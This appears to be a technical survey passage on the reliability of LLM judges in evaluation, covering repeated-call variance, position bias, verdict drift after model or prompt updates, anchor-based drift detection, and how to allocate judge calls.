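| 60% in either order | 47.5% | 34.6% | 17.9% | 64.8% |
| 100% in one order, 20% in the other | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0% | 68.0% |

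The second judge's vote shares vary less, and it never picks the wrong answer. It scores worse under the strict rule but better if a coin flip decides ties.

Something similar happened when the researchers lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0. Two-against-two ties rose from 19.1 to 38.8 percent of votes. In 905 of the 929 ties they counted across several sets of votes at temperature zero, all four calls had chosen whichever answer came first. Accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points under the strict rule but rose by 8.0 points when a coin toss settled ties. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the 9.8-point gap between them is, because a coin toss gets half of the extra ties right.

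Under the strict rule, wrong decisions fell by 12.8 points, but decisions without a winner rose by 14.7. The strict rule is fairer if a person can review the undecided items with little effort, but not if leaving an item undecided is nearly as bad as getting it wrong.

### What low call variation shows about a single verdict

When call variation on an item is low, an evaluator who makes one call can infer that the verdict isn't due to chance in sampling. It could still change with the wording or the order, and it could be wrong.

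High call variation does, however, limit accuracy. If there are two possible verdicts and a judge is right with probability q on each call, two calls disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). When they disagree 30 percent of the time, q can be at most 82 percent, whereas it could be as high as 100 percent if they never disagreed.

LLM judges that give consistent verdicts but disagree with people are easy to find. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers and agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.97.

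| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average score compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.28 | 23.0 points higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.34 | 9.5 points higher |

The more repeatable judge was further from the human scores on both measures. These are weak judges, though, and all the answers came from a very small GPT-2 model. If most of the answers were poor, their quality varied little, which would lower the correlations.

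The next table compares the two repeatable but position-biased judges in *Reliability without Validity* with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed most with the human labels of the 21 judges tested. All ran on MT-Bench at temperature zero.

| Judge | Agreement between runs | Position bias | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.44 |
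| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.51 |

A position bias of 0.192 means one position won about 69 percent of the time instead of 50. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts still matched people's preference on 81 percent of the comparisons where people had a preference, so even a strong position bias leaves many verdicts unchanged.

The kappa values are low compared with the agreement rates of 81 to 85 percent, and much of the gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement rates leave out. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but if chance agreement is one third, as the paper assumes, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

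A model's agreement with itself is also only weak evidence that its answers are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and maths questions, 50 per question. Agreement correlated with correctness in every setup, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. The study tested answers rather than verdicts, but a judge that must first work out the correct answer faces the same difficulty.

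Repeatability is still useful for comparing judges. The three judges in *Rating Roulette* ranked in the same order for repeatability as for accuracy, and in the SAGE tests the judges with the fewest contradictions among their own verdicts also made fewer errors. Better models are often both more repeatable and more accurate. But repeatability is not a substitute for checking verdicts against labels, especially when the judges being compared are all highly repeatable.

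### Testing consistency before agreement with people

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests the two properties in sequence. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates the quality of an answer from the way a judge uses its scale:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

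In this formula, θ is the quality of the answer, βₖ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or more, and α is how sharply its scores respond to quality. The researchers made three small changes to each prompt, adding typos, line breaks or synonyms. Each version has its own α and β, but θ stays the same for all.

The first phase tests whether the judge measures anything consistently. One statistic, C_V, shows how much the range of quality within each score changes between versions of the prompt, and should be at most 0.1. The other, ρ, is the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and should be at least 0.7. The second phase compares the judge's estimates of quality with those based on human scores.

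None of the seven models passed the first phase on every criterion. GPT-4o passed easily when it rated the relevance of news summaries, with a C_V of 0.05 and a ρ of 0.92. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning generally helped, but not for every model. When the judges rated how natural a dialogue sounded, these changes lowered GPT-4o's C_V from 0.28 to 0.01 and raised GPT-4o mini's from 0.11 to 0.47.

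Consistency and validity differed most clearly when the judges rated images. Their ρ was between 0.80 and 0.96, so they separated the images consistently under a given prompt. But their scores had close to zero correlation with people's, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 for text. With text, the judges' estimates of quality rose with the human scores, though on a different scale. For some image tasks, the estimates didn't rise steadily with the human scores, which suggests that the judges were rating something other than what people rated.

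The image judges are an imperfect example of a consistent but invalid judge, because all of them failed the C_V test. The study also ran every judge at temperature zero and varied only the prompt, so its "intrinsic consistency" is closer to prompt dependence, as Feng, Meng and colleagues use the term, than to variation between repeated calls.

### Items with more than one reasonable rating

Checking an LLM judge against human labels assumes that those labels are right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater may consider several ratings reasonable. For example, a comment can be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another, but most rating tasks force the rater to choose one rating.

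Suppose 40 of 100 raters consider a comment toxic, 30 consider it harmless and 30 think either label is reasonable. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, "toxic" wins by 55 to 45. If they all choose "harmless" when in doubt, "harmless" wins by 60 to 40. The majority label can therefore change without any rater changing their view of the comment. The forced choices alone don't show how many raters found both labels reasonable, since 100 raters with firm opinions could also split 55 to 45.

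Judges differ in how they resolve such doubts. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, asking first for a single rating and then for every rating that could reasonably apply. They estimated how often a judge that chose the negative label would also accept the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 10 to 53 percent across the models.

Allowing for more than one reasonable rating can change which judge looks best. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first against people's forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable ratings, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which comments to filter out were 30 percent less consistent with people's. However, the researchers modelled these multiple ratings from the range of behaviour they had seen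 in the judges, rather than collecting them from people. The reversal therefore shows what can happen under plausible assumptions, but it doesn't establish which of the two judges toxicity better.

They prefer to fix this by adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters exactly when to use it. If forced-choice ratings have already been collected, they suggest collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their simulations, 100 items were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete data.

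Low agreement among people also weakens any test of a judge against them. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test of whether a judge can replace human annotators, becomes easier to pass as the annotators disagree more. A model that answers at random can pass once agreement among people falls below 0.1, so the paper recommends the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. *Whose Gold?* (2026) argues that a figure for agreement with people means little without a description of the annotator pool.

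### When instability marks a contested item

If an item has two reasonable verdicts, a judge's split votes may be useful information. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested this idea by having 13 models and three doctoral students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written rules.

The models disagreed with one another more often on texts that divided people. In the studies with higher human agreement, the chance that two randomly drawn model verdicts differed was 7.5 percent on texts where people were unanimous and 25 percent where they were split. In the other studies, the figures were 8.5 and 23.9 percent. Most models were also more sensitive to small prompt changes on the texts that divided people. Differences between repeated runs of a single model also helped identify these texts, but how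 much they helped varied.

Some of this disagreement came from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one study with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. Most recent models also agreed more with the people, though two older, smaller ones agreed less. An unstable verdict can be a reason to revise the rubric before replacing the judge.

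A judge's verdicts may also be unstable because it lacks relevant knowledge. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates this gap from real disagreement among experts. An extra expert label can correct the judge when it lacks knowledge, but can't settle a question on which experts disagree.

To test the difference, Lail used pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled, and had a judge predict how the labels would be distributed. Getting more labels for the items with the highest estimated ignorance reduced the error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for the items with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels reduced it by 14.3, so estimating ignorance added little here. The judge's stated confidence was no help. In a related test with loaded dice, it averaged 91 out of 100 when the judge had no information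 about a die and 15 when its predictions were almost perfect.

These two studies have different aims, so they send different items to people. Contested items are the most useful for finding gaps in a rubric, while expert labels are better used on items the judge has little information about. A split vote alone doesn't show which kind an item is.

Stability is weaker evidence, because a panel can agree on a wrong verdict, as Kohli's did. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tried to find such errors by combining a panel's uncertainty with two other signs: judges whose confidence doesn't fit the rest of the panel's verdicts, and verdicts that change when the prompt or the order changes. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the panel's majority was wrong 34.3 percent of the time. Adding the other signs helped, but in the half of the items that their method rated safest,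 the majority was still wrong 19.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent for the best of four simpler measures of uncertainty.

LLM judges may also agree on a question that divides experts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns of this for subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, where LLM judges tend to agree with one another more than people do. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a panel of LLM judges agreed much more closely on Thai bar exam essays than the human examiners did. The difference came almost entirely from three of 15 gradings, which depended on a point that the marking regulations didn't cover. Without those three, agreement (alpha) was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. One examiner read the rules differently from the other two, and none of 26 models read them that examiner's way. Someone looking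 for contested essays by checking where the models disagreed would probably have missed these three.

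## How verdicts shift when the judge model or its prompt is updated

A judge that gives repeatable verdicts today can give different ones next month if the provider replaces the model or someone edits the rubric. The evaluators may also change their minds about what makes an answer good. These changes last, unlike the small differences that a busy server causes on a pinned model.

### Model names and the models behind them

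OpenAI regularly points its alias "chat-latest" at newer models, and its *Changelog* lists new versions in May, June and August 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

More specific model names can start pointing to a different model too. On 8 October 2026, Google began automatically redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing 3.7 Flash. An evaluator who had specified 3.7 Flash would have started getting verdicts from a different judge without changing any code.

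Anthropic promises more stability. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one snapshot whose weights and configuration never change. Older models also have short aliases that point to the latest snapshot. Updates to surrounding infrastructure, such as safety classifiers, can still cause minor differences in behaviour. Each ID also has its own retirement schedule, so a pinned judge must eventually be replaced.

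In Sunkavalli's essay study, Claude Sonnet 4 graded all the Portuguese essays but none of the English ones, because its provider restricted access to it as a legacy model partway through.

### How far an update moves the scores

The 977 Portuguese essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli compared the average scores from older and newer models.

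| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so the effect of the second could not have been predicted from the first. Because all the judges ran on one hosting platform, changes in how the platform served them could account for part of the difference.

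A newer judge might be worth the disruption if it were more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this with four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. The table shows the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, along with the best judge of any kind on each dataset.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (419 misleading pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
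| PandaLM (894 pairs from varied tasks) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (200 technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The researchers ran 18 significance tests comparing neighbouring models. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant gain only in the step from 1.7B to 4B, on both LLMBar (from 46.3 to 61.7 percent) and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points from the previous one, and none of those differences was significant even without the correction.

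Two judges can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If each is right on 85 percent of the 894 PandaLM pairs, each makes about 134 errors. Their verdicts all match if they make the same errors, but they disagree on about 268 pairs, or 30 percent, if their errors never overlap.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured changes in individual scores. They used open models with fixed weights, so no provider could alter a judge during the study. Each judge scored proposals for machine learning research, and they checked which proposals ranked in the top 30 percent. They also ran each version twice to see how much the selection changed without an update.

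| Update | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Top 30% that changed | Increase over an unchanged rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

These results contradict the common belief that newer judges are always stricter. They also show that an average can hide opposing changes. Gemma's average hardly moved, and the change was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so the two effects mostly cancelled out.

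Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different rationale for each one and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so only the score had stopped being useful. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores. On code reviews, the same model's scores separated good work from bad.

### Edited prompts and changing criteria

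Editing the prompt can move scores more than replacing the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared the two changes, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the original judge and scores from 0 to 1. Switching to Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the average on each criterion by at most 0.07. Keeping the model but telling it to reserve the top score for flawless work, and to choose the lower score when undecided, reduced the average by 0.15 for helpfulness and by 0.23 for the overall quality of summaries. Only 26 percent of the summary quality scores stayed the same.

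Sometimes a rubric changes because its writers have learned something. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns written criteria into automatic checks and compares the results with the user's own grades. The practitioners judged how well a model had picked out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets.

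Some participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of mistakes. Others reinterpreted the criteria they had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only most of them to be. One participant gave some outputs bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't think the outputs were bad.

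The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they only learned what their criteria were by grading. They had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would have, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model can produce new kinds of output. A study of nine people on one small task can't settle that question, but it gives a good reason to read some outputs before fixing a rubric, and to grade earlier outputs again after changing it.

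### How anchor items reveal a stricter judge

When scores fall, either the product or the judge may have changed. Anchor items help separate these causes. They are a fixed set, usually with human labels, that the judge rescores at intervals.

Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to score its support assistant's answers from 1 to 10. The average falls from 7.8 in March to 6.9 in June. The company updated the assistant in May, so the team suspects the update lowered the scores. But someone also edited the judge's prompt that month. The team has five anchors, all old answers from the assistant.

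| Anchor | Human score | Judge in March | Judge in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 6.2 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

The anchor texts are the same in both months, so the update to the assistant can't have affected their scores. The judge now scores them 0.8 points lower on average. If it also scores live answers 0.8 points lower, the change in the judge accounts for 0.8 of the 0.9-point fall. If the anchors' average score had stayed at 6.6, the team would have needed to examine the assistant or check whether customers had started asking harder questions.

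The team could have detected this change without the human scores. If h is the human score, and y and y′ are the judge's old and new scores, the change in the judge's gap from the human is (y′ − h) − (y − h) = y′ − y, so h cancels out. The human scores are useful for deciding which version to trust. The judge's average error on the anchors rose from 0.4 to 0.8 points, so the edit made it less accurate.

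Five anchors are too few in practice, because random variation could produce a similar fall. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five updates at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the 19-point Opus change took about 100. The anchors also need to resemble the live answers, because a judge can become stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work, as Gemma did.

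### A test that allows checking at any time

Teams that monitor a product look at its scores constantly, but an ordinary statistical test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has that rate only for a single look at the data. Repeating the test after every new score raises the chance of a false alarm. When Li did this on simulated data in which nothing had changed, the test gave a false alarm in 75 percent of runs.

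Li's alternative uses two judges. A cheap judge scores every live item, and a strong judge, which serves as the reference for quality, scores a sample of 30 percent. One test looks for a fall in product quality in these scores. After every fifth live item, the strong judge also scores one of 200 anchors, and a second test looks for changes in its gap from the human labels:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

Here y is the judge's score and h is the human's, both from 0 to 1. Before monitoring starts, the evaluator calculates q, the average of g over all the anchors.

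The second test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. To detect a stricter judge, it starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

e = 1 + λ(q − g)

The stake λ depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, e has an expected value of 1, so the bets are fair and the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 percent, however often anyone checks. Five criteria and two directions of change make ten such bets, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10 percent.

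If the judge becomes stricter by 0.15, g falls by 0.075 on average. With λ = 1 and no random variation, the wealth grows by 7.5 percent per anchor and passes 100 after 64 anchors, or 320 live items.

When both tests raise an alarm, Li's rule is to treat the judge as the cause if the anchor alarm comes first, or if it follows the quality alarm within a set number of items, called the guard window. Otherwise, Li treats the product as the cause.

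Li simulated streams of 1,200 items from HelpSteer2 (assistant responses) and TL;DR (summaries), running each simulation 60 times and changing the judge after item 300. The guard window was 300 items for the stricter prompt and 50 for the artificial shift.

| Change to the strong judge | Correctly blamed on the judge, HelpSteer2 | Median delay | Correctly blamed on the judge, TL;DR | Median delay |
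|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced by 3.5 Flash | 60 of 60 | 498 items | 50 of 60 | 555 items |
| Stricter prompt | 57 of 60 | 370 items | 60 of 60 | 205 items |
| Artificial shift of −0.25 | 60 of 60 | 120 items | 55 of 60 | 140 items |

The stricter prompt is a better test than the newer model of whether the method finds the right cause. The newer model was more lenient, and the quality test detects only falling scores, so the method could hardly have attributed that change to the product.

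The anchor test also has to detect judge changes fast enough. With only 50 anchors and one anchor call for every 20 live items, the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs where only the judge had changed. Real declines in the product were harder to detect, and the main setup correctly identified 41 of 60 on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR.

This setup cost about 64 percent as much as scoring every item with the strong judge. A version that cost 21 percent as much missed most product declines. If the judge and the product change together, the rule flags only the judge, so the team still has to check the product afterwards. The anchors can also become outdated. If a team deliberately adopts a new standard, the alarm will correctly report a change in the judge, but people will need to relabel the anchors before anyone can tell whether the new scores are right.

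### Keeping records and switching judges

An evaluator can trace a shift in verdicts to its cause only if the records show which judge setup was in use at the time. It helps to store the model ID, settings, full prompt and rubric version with every verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also recommends keeping the raw replies, whether the software could parse them, and what it did when it couldn't.

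In the study's debate experiment, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict when Qwen3 1.7B debated with GLM-5.1. But whenever the software couldn't read a first-round reply, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it didn't log how often this happened. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

Before a planned switch, Zhang and Yang recommend running both versions on a set of anchors, which takes about 200 calls. The right response depends on what changed:

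- If more than half of the new scores are identical, or the new judge barely separates good items from bad ones, don't use it.
- If the ranking changed by more than it does between reruns of the same version, score the old items again with the new judge, or keep the old one.
- If only the general level of the scores moved, use the anchors to fit a correction.

Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, so these are working rules. They later applied them to the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and found that it needed a correction. In a larger test, the two versions put 33 percent of the proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. The correction reduced this to 19 percent, which is still a lot if each decision matters.

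### Whether the number of calls matters

Repeating the call doesn't remove this kind of drift. If an update shifts a judge's scores by δ, and the random error of one call has variance σ², the average of k calls has an expected squared error, relative to the old average, of

δ² + σ²/k

More calls reduce only the second term. With a shift of 0.8 points and σ = 1, the total falls from 1.64 with one call to 0.74 with ten, but it cannot fall below 0.64. Sunkavalli likewise found that averaging repeated calls made scores steadier but not more accurate. Repeated calls can make a shift easier to detect, though. For the 20-essay check, Sunkavalli averaged three scores per essay from each version.

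Protocols with more models and prompts have more versions to pin. If each model has a 10 percent chance of being replaced each month, independently of the others, a single judge has a 10 percent chance of changing and a panel of five has a 41 percent chance that at least one member will change (1 − 0.9⁵). But if the panel averages its scores, a shift of 0.8 points in one member moves the result by only 0.16. A panel's scores therefore tend to shift more often but by less, unless several members come from the same provider and change together.

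Debate lacks this protection, because a change in one model can affect what the others write. A multi-turn protocol that uses one model throughout has only that model to pin, as single-call judging does, but it has more prompts, and editing an early one can affect every later turn.

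## Choosing how many calls to make and what to report

The right number of calls depends on how the evaluator will use the verdicts. A team comparing two chatbots needs an accurate average over many items, while a team deciding whether one essay passes needs an accurate verdict on that essay. Repeated calls usually improve an average only slightly, but they can greatly improve a single verdict.

### Averages over many items

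Suppose an evaluator judges n items R times each, in independent calls, and averages all the verdicts. The variance of that average is

Var = σ²_item / n + σ²_call / (nR)

Here σ²_item is the variance of the true average verdict across items, and σ²_call is the variance of verdicts across calls on the same item. Repeating the call more times per item shrinks only the second term, while adding items shrinks both.

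For example, an item variance of 0.20 and a call variance of 0.05 fit a pass-fail judge (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) that passes half of all items and gives different verdicts on 10 percent of the items it judges twice. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the measured average, and it is the typical distance between that average and the true one.

| Design | Total calls | Standard error |
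|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one call each | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 200 items, five calls each | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 200 items, one call each | 200 | 0.035 |

With a budget of 1,000 calls, judging 1,000 items once each gives half the standard error of judging 200 items five times each. If only 200 items exist, judging each five times instead of once lowers the standard error by about 8 percent, and unlimited repeats would lower it by only 11 percent.

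The formula assumes that the calls are independent and that the items are a random sample of the cases the evaluator cares about. The comparison at 1,000 calls also assumes that a new item costs no more than a repeat, which is often false because a new item needs a question and an answer from the system under test. With these variances, a second call per item is a better use of money than adding new items only if preparing an item costs more than eight judge calls. A chatbot's one-paragraph reply rarely costs that much, but an agent's hour-long coding run may.

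If evaluators care only about the 200 items they have, perhaps because they are a fixed benchmark, the item term disappears. Five calls per item then lower the standard error from 0.016 to 0.007. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, credits the US standards institute NIST with a similar distinction between accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy in general.

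Repeated calls also help more when two systems answer the same questions. Hard questions lower both scores, so much of the item variance cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the difference has an item variance of 0.10 and a call variance of 0.10, going from one call to five on each of 200 items lowers the standard error from 0.032 to 0.024. Judging 1,000 items once takes the same number of calls and lowers it further, to 0.014.

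Measurements on tasks other than judging also suggest that repeating the same call has limited value. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, Messing found that, for a fixed number of calls, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of adding new questions and then, when they ran out, varying the prompt. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 for models rerun on a coding benchmark. If these correlations are the share of variance between items, unlimited repeats would lower the standard error by at most 23 percent at the lowest correlation and under 3 percent at the highest.

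Repeated calls on the same item are not independent observations, so treating the 1,000 verdicts on 200 items as independent would give a standard error of 0.016, half the true value. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item carried as much information as one to two independent ratings. Counting all ten as independent made the standard error about 2.7 times too small. The simplest remedy is to average the verdicts on each item and calculate the standard error from those averages.

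### Variance from the choice of judge and prompt

The formula covers one judge with one prompt. Another judge might give a different average on the same items, and adding items or repeats won't reveal this.

Messing measured these sources of variance on 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges. The choice of judge, together with its interactions with the item and the prompt, accounted for 73 percent of the variance in the average score. Variation between repeated calls accounted for less than half a percent. Three judges are too few to estimate the 73 percent figure precisely, but it stayed between 68 and 83 percent when Messing left out any one judge.

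Based on those shares, using three judges and three prompts, with no repeats, is projected to lower the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of one judge with one prompt. Using five prompts and repeating every call eight times would cost 120 times as much as one judge with one prompt and lower the standard error by only a further 5 percent.

A judge that is equally strict with every system does no harm to a comparison, since the difference between the scores stays the same. The harm comes from a judge that favours one system. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) includes this in its formula for the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can detect:

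MDD ≈ 1.96 × √(2σ²_δ)

where σ²_δ is the error variance of one system's score relative to the others. Suppose judges' favouritism towards individual systems has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference can't fall below 5.5 points, however many items there are. With three independent judges, the limit is 3.2.

More data can make a result look more certain than it is. In a simulation on Chatbot Arena comparisons, Messing calculated 95 percent confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt, then checked whether they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78 percent of the intervals did, because they had narrowed around the average for that one judge and prompt. The simulation measures how much results depend on the choice of judge and prompt, not how far they are from human opinion.

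Averaging over all 15 combinations also brought the verdicts closer to human votes. Agreement rose from 67.0 to 72.5 percent when the judges scored answers separately, but only from 68.3 to 69.6 percent when they compared answers directly. Pairwise judging therefore improves little with 15 times as many calls.

### Decisions about single items

A moderation decision or an exam grade has no other items to average with, so the item term is irrelevant and an unlucky call can decide the outcome. Repeating every call would be wasteful, though, because most verdicts are not close. A cheaper procedure has three steps:

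1. Judge every item once.
2. Repeat the call only for items near the threshold.
3. Accept a clear majority, and send a split vote to a person.

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 essays from 1 to 10, and the pass mark is 6. The evaluator accepts scores of 8 or more as passes and 3 or less as fails, then makes four more calls for each of the 250 essays in between. This takes 2,000 calls in total, compared with 5,000 if every essay were scored five times. If at least four of an essay's five scores fall on the same side of the pass mark, the evaluator accepts that result. If the scores split three to two, a teacher grades the essay.

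The evaluator can set the width of the band with a pilot, scoring perhaps 50 essays five times each and choosing a band wide enough that essays outside it almost never cross the pass mark. For pairwise judging, which has no score, the evaluator can call the judge once with the answers in each order and investigate further only if the two verdicts disagree.

This procedure can't detect an item that the judge confidently gets wrong every time, so a person should also check a random sample of the verdicts that were never close.

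### Evidence on adaptive repetition

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, studied how to divide a fixed number of calls among items whose scores vary by different amounts. An evaluator who knew those variances should give each item calls in proportion to its variance, so an item with nine times the variance of another would get nine times as many. In practice the variances are unknown, so their method first gives every item the same number of calls, then gives each further call to the item with the highest estimated variance relative to the number of calls it has already had.

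Saha and colleagues tested the adaptive method on 1,000 answers by drawing from 30 stored ratings of each, and measured the largest error on any answer. With GPT-4.1 nano rating helpfulness, equal repetition had an error of 0.41 after 50,000 calls and 0.29 after 100,000. The adaptive method reached 0.27 after 50,000. They conclude that it needs about half as many calls as equal repetition. That is fair as an average, but the adaptive method with 50,000 calls beat equal repetition with 100,000 in only four of eight combinations of judge and criterion.

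These budgets are also far larger than most evaluators would consider. The method spent about 20 calls on every answer before it began to adapt, so an evaluator who makes only five calls per item would get no benefit. When the researchers shortened this phase to about 11 calls, the advantage had disappeared by the 50,000th call. They measured error as the distance from the judge's own long-run average, which may itself be wrong. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the approach to several judges with different prices and variances.

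Results are less encouraging for schemes that use a judge's uncertainty to decide where better labels are needed. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a rule meant to make the overall estimate more precise by requesting trusted labels for the prompts where the judge's scores for the answers differ little. With labels for half the prompts, the rule produced twice the variance of choosing prompts at random, although an ideal choice would have cut it by 77 percent. The prompts with similar scores were not the ones with the most uncertain outcomes.

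Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 mini score answers first and used the larger GPT-5.4 when the small model's scores varied. They tried three versions of this method and recommend none of them. One version, which blended the two models' scores according to that variance, reached 80.2 percent accuracy on new examples, while averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 reached 81.5 percent.

Choosing between a single call and a vote once for a whole evaluation may work better than choosing for each item. Feng and colleagues used pilot calls to make this choice in each of five setups. On 120 new items, the chosen strategy beat the rejected one by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The gain over always voting is probably smaller, since there is no gain in any setup where they chose the vote.

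None of these studies tests the three-step procedure for single items. The number of calls it saves can be calculated, but sending split votes to a person helps find the judge's errors only if the judge is wrong more often on those items. An evaluator can check this by comparing the error rate on split votes with the error rate on the random sample.

### MagicSchool's unanimous rule

A deployment at MagicSchool, whose AI tools millions of teachers use, repeats calls in only one direction. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check the company's products after the fact for failures, such as a reply that ignores a student in distress or one that stops mid-sentence. Analysts review the flags and decide whether to change the product, while a separate system handles moderation in real time.

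The analysts were getting too many false alarms. Over six months, a second LLM judge re-examined 140,000 failures that the first judges had reported, and it failed to confirm 94 percent of them. The team then made three changes to 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure:

- Up to five repeated calls, with a flag only if every call returns a fail. MagicSchool calls this a panel, but all the calls go to the same model with the same rubric.
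- A judge model chosen separately for each evaluator.
- Softer rubrics, which reserve a fail for clear and serious cases.

The calls for each item run one after another and stop once the item passes. Most items pass on the first call, so the average stays close to one call per item.

The researchers ran the evaluators on 2,482 synthetic test cases before and after the changes. Precision is the share of flags that a later audit confirmed as real failures.

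| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

A system that never flags anything would also have no false alarms, so the team built a second set of 570 severe failures. People reviewed each case to make sure the failure was unmistakable. The new setups caught all 570, while the old ones had caught between 73 and 100 percent, depending on the evaluator. The check also led the team to reject one rubric, which had passed a reply that answered a student's academic question but ignored the words "I can't take this anymore".

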